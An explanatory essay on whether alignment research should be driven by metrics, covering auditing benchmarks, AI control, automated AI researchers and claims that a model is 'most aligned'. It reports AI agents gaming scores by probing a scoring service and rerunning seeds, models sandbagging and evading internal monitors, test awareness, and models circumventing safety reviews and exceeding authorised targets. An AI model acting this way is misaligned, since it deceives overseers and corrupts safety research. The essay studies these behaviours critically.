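Ngo mainly objects that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they mislead people about what they are working on. He thinks alignment is hard largely because machine learning researchers have pursued higher scores instead of explaining how their systems think. He also argues that deep advances change which questions people ask, so nobody can score them in advance. Before Darwin, predicting which open problems in biology a theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as thinking of the theory. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, rather than optimise a proxy that someone else designed.

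Marks replied that a good way to validate an insight is to solve a problem that nobody else can. In 1945, atomic physicists showed that they understood something new by producing a larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible. He agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, and said he had criticised other researchers for proposing bad problems. But he thought Ngo's argument counted against setting any concrete problem in advance, whether or not it came with a number. He added that although confusion may be normal in a young field, it isn't desirable, so an advance that shows which approaches are working is still welcome.

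The history of physics partly supports both sides. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and general relativity explained the discrepancy. An existing problem therefore helped to test a revolutionary idea, but physicists would have made little progress by organising their whole field around Mercury. The atomic bomb is a less helpful example for Marks, because anyone could see whether it had worked, while a safety method can fail without anyone noticing.

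Both men reject bad metrics, so much of their dispute is about whether an agent's success rate is a good metric. AuditBench showed that some tools that seemed useful in isolation misled the agent. This supports Marks, but the best tool depended on how the researchers had implanted the flaws. One commenter on Marks's essay would hesitate to trust a new model that passed an audit, even if that audit had found planted flaws every time. A capable system might exploit whatever its auditors fail to look for, and researchers do not understand neural networks well enough to rule this out.

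Another commenter argued that alignment is an engineering problem, whose aim is to give systems certain properties and not only to understand them. On this view, Ngo's picture of science assumes that others can easily check a good idea once someone has had it. Where checking is hard, only the leading figures can judge the work, so a measure that anyone can apply would make the field less dependent on them. This is a good argument for measures that are themselves easy to check, but a misleading score would make the field depend on whoever designed the test instead.

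One commenter objects that it matters little whether a tool raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60%, because most auditing methods will probably succeed almost always or almost never on a given test model. In the commenter's view, researchers should instead look for flaws that no existing method finds, and then for a method that clearly finds them. Marks agreed that building the test models is the hard part, but he still wants agents because they make audits repeatable. A human auditor can't audit the same model again after learning the answer, but a researcher can run a fresh agent as often as necessary during a project.

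### Scores for research now and scores for dangerous systems

A commenter who works on *AI control*, the study of safeguards that prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it, distinguished two purposes of a metric. Researchers may want a metric that guides their work today, and they may also want one they can still use when they have a dangerous system. The commenter thought that Marks was mostly discussing the first, and that control has its greatest advantage over alignment research in the second.

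Control researchers can let a model attack a set of safeguards and count how often it succeeds. Marks guessed that they can reuse this measure on each new model without worrying much about changes in training, because it mostly tests abilities. Alignment auditors have to find out what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to attack, and changes in training could affect this in unfamiliar ways.

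The advantage may be temporary. Another participant in the discussion noted that these measurements lose their meaning once a model can reliably hold back during tests. A control test would then overstate how well the safeguards work, because the model would not really have tried to defeat them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when testers push it to do so, which suggests that models are no longer far from this point.

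### An earlier case for benchmarks

In a 2022 series of essays on pragmatic AI safety, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a more general case for metrics. They thought researchers could have the most influence at the boundary between confusion and order. Before a metric exists, people struggle to make progress on a problem or to know whether they have made any. Once it exists, many others can start work, so designing it can direct a whole field's effort. After years of improvement the easy gains are gone, and they thought the researcher should then move on.

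Hendrycks and Woodside also think that people have stretched Goodhart's law too far. A measure may degrade under pressure, but it need not collapse if something else counteracts that pressure. Large companies pursue profit without hiring killers to remove competitors, because governments watch for this and punish it. Similarly, other systems could monitor an AI system that pursues an imperfect objective, while its designers keep refining the objective. They admit that a system far more intelligent than the others could get past many more of these defences, so their argument depends on keeping the defenders strong.

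They attached the condition that researchers should also measure general capability alongside safety, a condition many safety benchmarks later failed to meet. Their example was anomaly detection, in which an image classifier has to recognise inputs unlike those it learned from. Better classifiers were usually better at this too. But according to the trend, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88% on a standard measure of anomaly detection, where guessing gives 50%. To do better, researchers needed a method that improved anomaly detection beyond the trend, not just more capable classifiers.

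Hendrycks and Woodside recommend many metrics and expect to replace them, so Ngo's objection applies less to their proposal than to a single measure for a whole field. It still applies to the choice of what to measure. Anomaly detection is easy to score, but a high score does not show that a system has acceptable aims.

### Proxy tasks in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model, and for years many of them treated understanding as the goal. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), after results such as sparse autoencoders failing to beat a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent. They recommend starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on a *proxy task*, a concrete task that researchers can attempt today and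 whose results should indicate progress on that problem.

To choose a task, researchers first decide on their ultimate aim, which the team calls a north star. They then work out how a method might help achieve that aim, and find a task that the method would have to succeed at if they were right. For example, someone who wants to know how a model will behave in use might try to suppress its awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers should also try the simplest method first, since a more complicated one is worth using only if it does better.

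This is a looser proposal than Marks's. Each project can have its own task, so a badly chosen task wastes one project rather than misdirecting a field. It also leaves more room for the exploration that Ngo values, because researchers can study a model freely before using a task to check what they think they have learned. But results from different projects are hard to compare, which was one of Marks's reasons for wanting standard test models.

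Nanda and colleagues prefer tasks on real models. One commenter objected that if the worry is about future systems, all present tasks are proxies, and the problems of current models may be poor proxies. For example, *prefilling*, in which a tester writes the beginning of a model's reply to get it to reveal something, may work well now because models don't check for it. A more capable model might detect it, and methods that examine the model's internal activity might then work better. Researchers can test this today by teaching a model organism about prefilling, whereas a comparison on ordinary models could favour prefilling.

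A co-author of the post replied that constructed models are fine for testing a narrow, specified effect, but doubted that researchers would learn much by exploring them freely. The commenter largely agreed. A sensible division of labour, then, is to look for new phenomena in real models and use constructed ones to check whether a method would still work after a particular change.

### When AI agents do the research

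These arguments mostly concern human researchers, who may need months to raise a score. AI agents can now try hundreds of methods in a few days, so they will find a measure's weaknesses much sooner.

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered whether people could safely hand alignment research to AI systems. He distinguished research that people can judge by a number from *conceptual research*, such as working out how a scheming model would behave. In conceptual research, there may be no experiment or proof to settle a disagreement, so people have to rely on judging the arguments. Much of ordinary science lies between the two. A critic thought the distinction unnecessary, since what matters is how easily others can verify progress. Carlsmith accepted this but thought it important to explain why some work is easier to verify, and he named experiments and formal methods as two of the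 main reasons.

In an experiment from 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem from the easily scored end of this range. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

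The ceiling is the strong student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% scores 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% scores 0.97.

In one experiment, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting which chat answers people prefer, and the best method scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

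The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. They retrained the same model with many random starting points and kept the run that happened to score highest. They could also extract a correct answer from the scoring service by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment.

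A test on harder or different questions would not have caught all of this, because some of the mathematics and coding shortcuts worked there too. The researchers therefore disqualified entries in which they found cheating, and used mathematics and coding only to check methods the agents had developed on the chat data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding.

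The gains did not carry over to a large production model. The team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, and the result improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. They suspect that they failed to get a strong enough signal from the model, and they tried only one simple way of getting it.

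### Several benchmarks at once

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents work on ten faults, including deception and flattery, and designed the scoring to make gaming harder. For each fault, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. To get that score, the team calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get 53% from an ordinary average but zero from the geometric mean.

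For each fault, the leading method scored better than the untrained model on a benchmark whose score the agents had never tried to raise. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on larger models and did better in nearly all of their Petri audits. But when the agents raised the score on only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. This is some of the best evidence that a field can safely pursue scores if it uses several at once and reserves others for checking. However, all of the checks were tests, and Chen and colleagues did not measure behaviour in use or whether the improvements survived extensive further training.

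The human comparison is less informative. The best agent method beat the best proposal from 28 experienced researchers on every fault they addressed, but these researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best score was also the highest of roughly 150. If all the methods were equally good, luck alone would put the winner about 2.6 standard errors above its true score.

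The experiment also shows how a property can decline when it is measured imprecisely. To protect general ability, the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Yet the instruction-following score fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. With only 200 prompts, the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points, so these methods passed. Any one of the drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten, even though some of the methods share a starting model.

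Only 39 of 1,601 methods involved confirmed cheating, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that would try harder.

Agents may also make research more uniform, as Ngo fears a shared metric would. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents that weren't given different starting points soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. In the follow-up, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used one approach. When the researchers accepted only novel methods, the winning method did much better in Petri audits of power-seeking but worse in audits of flattery. So variety can uncover better methods, but a method isn't better just because it is novel.

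### Researchers that hold back

An AI system doing research could also do poor work on purpose. This is a practical worry because GPT-6 Astra can underperform without being detected, and OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These tests don't show whether Astra would do this without being asked.

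Evidence is mixed on whether Astra undermines safety research of its own accord. The UK AI Security Institute found no sabotage of safety research and very few refusals to help when it tested Astra without prompting it to misbehave. But Marcus Williams, who works at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was holding back on safety-related tasks it disliked. His worry is not a measured result, though the institute's finding is weaker evidence when a model can underperform undetected.

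Deliberate underperformance could distort comparisons between safety methods. Suppose a company asks Astra to implement two methods and Astra objects to only one of them. The method it objects to may score worse because Astra did worse work on it, and the company might drop the better method.

The concern that models might deliberately underperform on safety research is also a reason to measure their performance. Researchers could give a model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as ordinary work, and see whether it does worse on the safety tasks. The same behaviour would be much harder to detect in conceptual work, where a weak argument might reflect reluctance, a lack of ability or a hard question. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that, even without deliberate underperformance, current models barely seem to try on tasks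 that are very hard to check.

Anthropic concludes from its experiments that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. If so, people would spend more time designing tests and less trying to pass them. This would answer part of Ngo's complaint, because designing a good test requires the understanding he wants researchers to develop. But a bad test would also waste more effort, since thousands of agents could spend a week improving the wrong thing.

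### Scores as public claims

Companies also use alignment scores to tell the public how well their research is going. In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, published an essay called *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour in another and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much less in September 2025 than Anthropic's models had in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved less still in November. Models from OpenAI and Google had also improved.

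Leike calls this very imperfect measure "the best alignment metric we have to date". He considered whether the models had merely become better at recognising audits. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement. He does not extend this judgment to other companies' models.

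Anthropic uses the audits to choose its training methods as well as to measure their success. This weakens the argument, and better detection of test awareness would not fix it. AEI, an American think tank, quotes Leike as saying that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Such a metric is useful for research, but using it to choose methods makes a rising score weaker evidence of improvement in anything the audits leave out. The gains at OpenAI and Google are more independent evidence, provided that those companies were not training against similar audits.

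Leike limits his optimism to models whose work people can still understand. Beyond that point, he writes, researchers would be trying to raise a score on a test they could neither inspect nor fully trust. He proposes building an AI researcher about as good as a human one and trusting it with the harder problem. A reader replied that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Asking the model to repeat its most interesting results, as Leike suggests, would catch chance errors but not errors that all the copies share.

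Others draw different conclusions from similar evidence. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI judges that models have become more aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. In a piece published by Redwood Research, the writer says the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 led him to expect very well-aligned models, but in practice they frequently seemed misaligned to him. One person's experience can't replace a systematic test, but it can reveal faults the test wasn't designed to detect.

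### The "most aligned" model

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* described the new model as both "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" and "our most aligned model". The alignment tests in the system card compare Astra with earlier OpenAI models, so they are evidence about the second claim, but they do not show that Astra is more aligned than models from Anthropic or Google.

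The evidence that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol is fairly broad. When a warning or error message blocked a task, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Sol tried to circumvent an automated safety review in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra cannot have been trained directly on them. In the coding simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, a difference too large to put down to chance. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, so even this comparison depends on which behaviour matters most.

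The most striking result came from hacking exercises in which OpenAI gave the models very difficult or impossible tasks and an improper shortcut. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This result is harder to interpret because Astra could be well behaved, could have recognised the trap, or could have been trained out of a few familiar kinds of misconduct without any change in its underlying motives. OpenAI's head of alignment, Kai Chen, answered that the main improvements came from general techniques developed long before the company designed this exercise.

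OpenAI tried to separate better behaviour from test awareness in the coding simulation. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When the company looked only at cases where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence than the zero in the hacking exercise, but it is not decisive, because Astra's greater control over its written reasoning could hide both awareness and misbehaviour.

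Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. Transformer, a publication about AI, cited this conclusion when it criticised OpenAI's claim. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Astra was more aligned than Sol, though it gamed alignment tests more often. He also thought that misalignment in OpenAI's models had been increasing over the longer term, so a model can be more aligned than its predecessor without reversing the trend.

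The policy researcher Miles Brundage thought companies should not yet call any model the "most aligned", given the uncertainty about test awareness and monitoring. The AI researcher Gavin Leech asked OpenAI and Anthropic to write "benchmark-aligned" if that was all they meant. OpenAI could have avoided much of the criticism by reporting that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in the situations it had tested.
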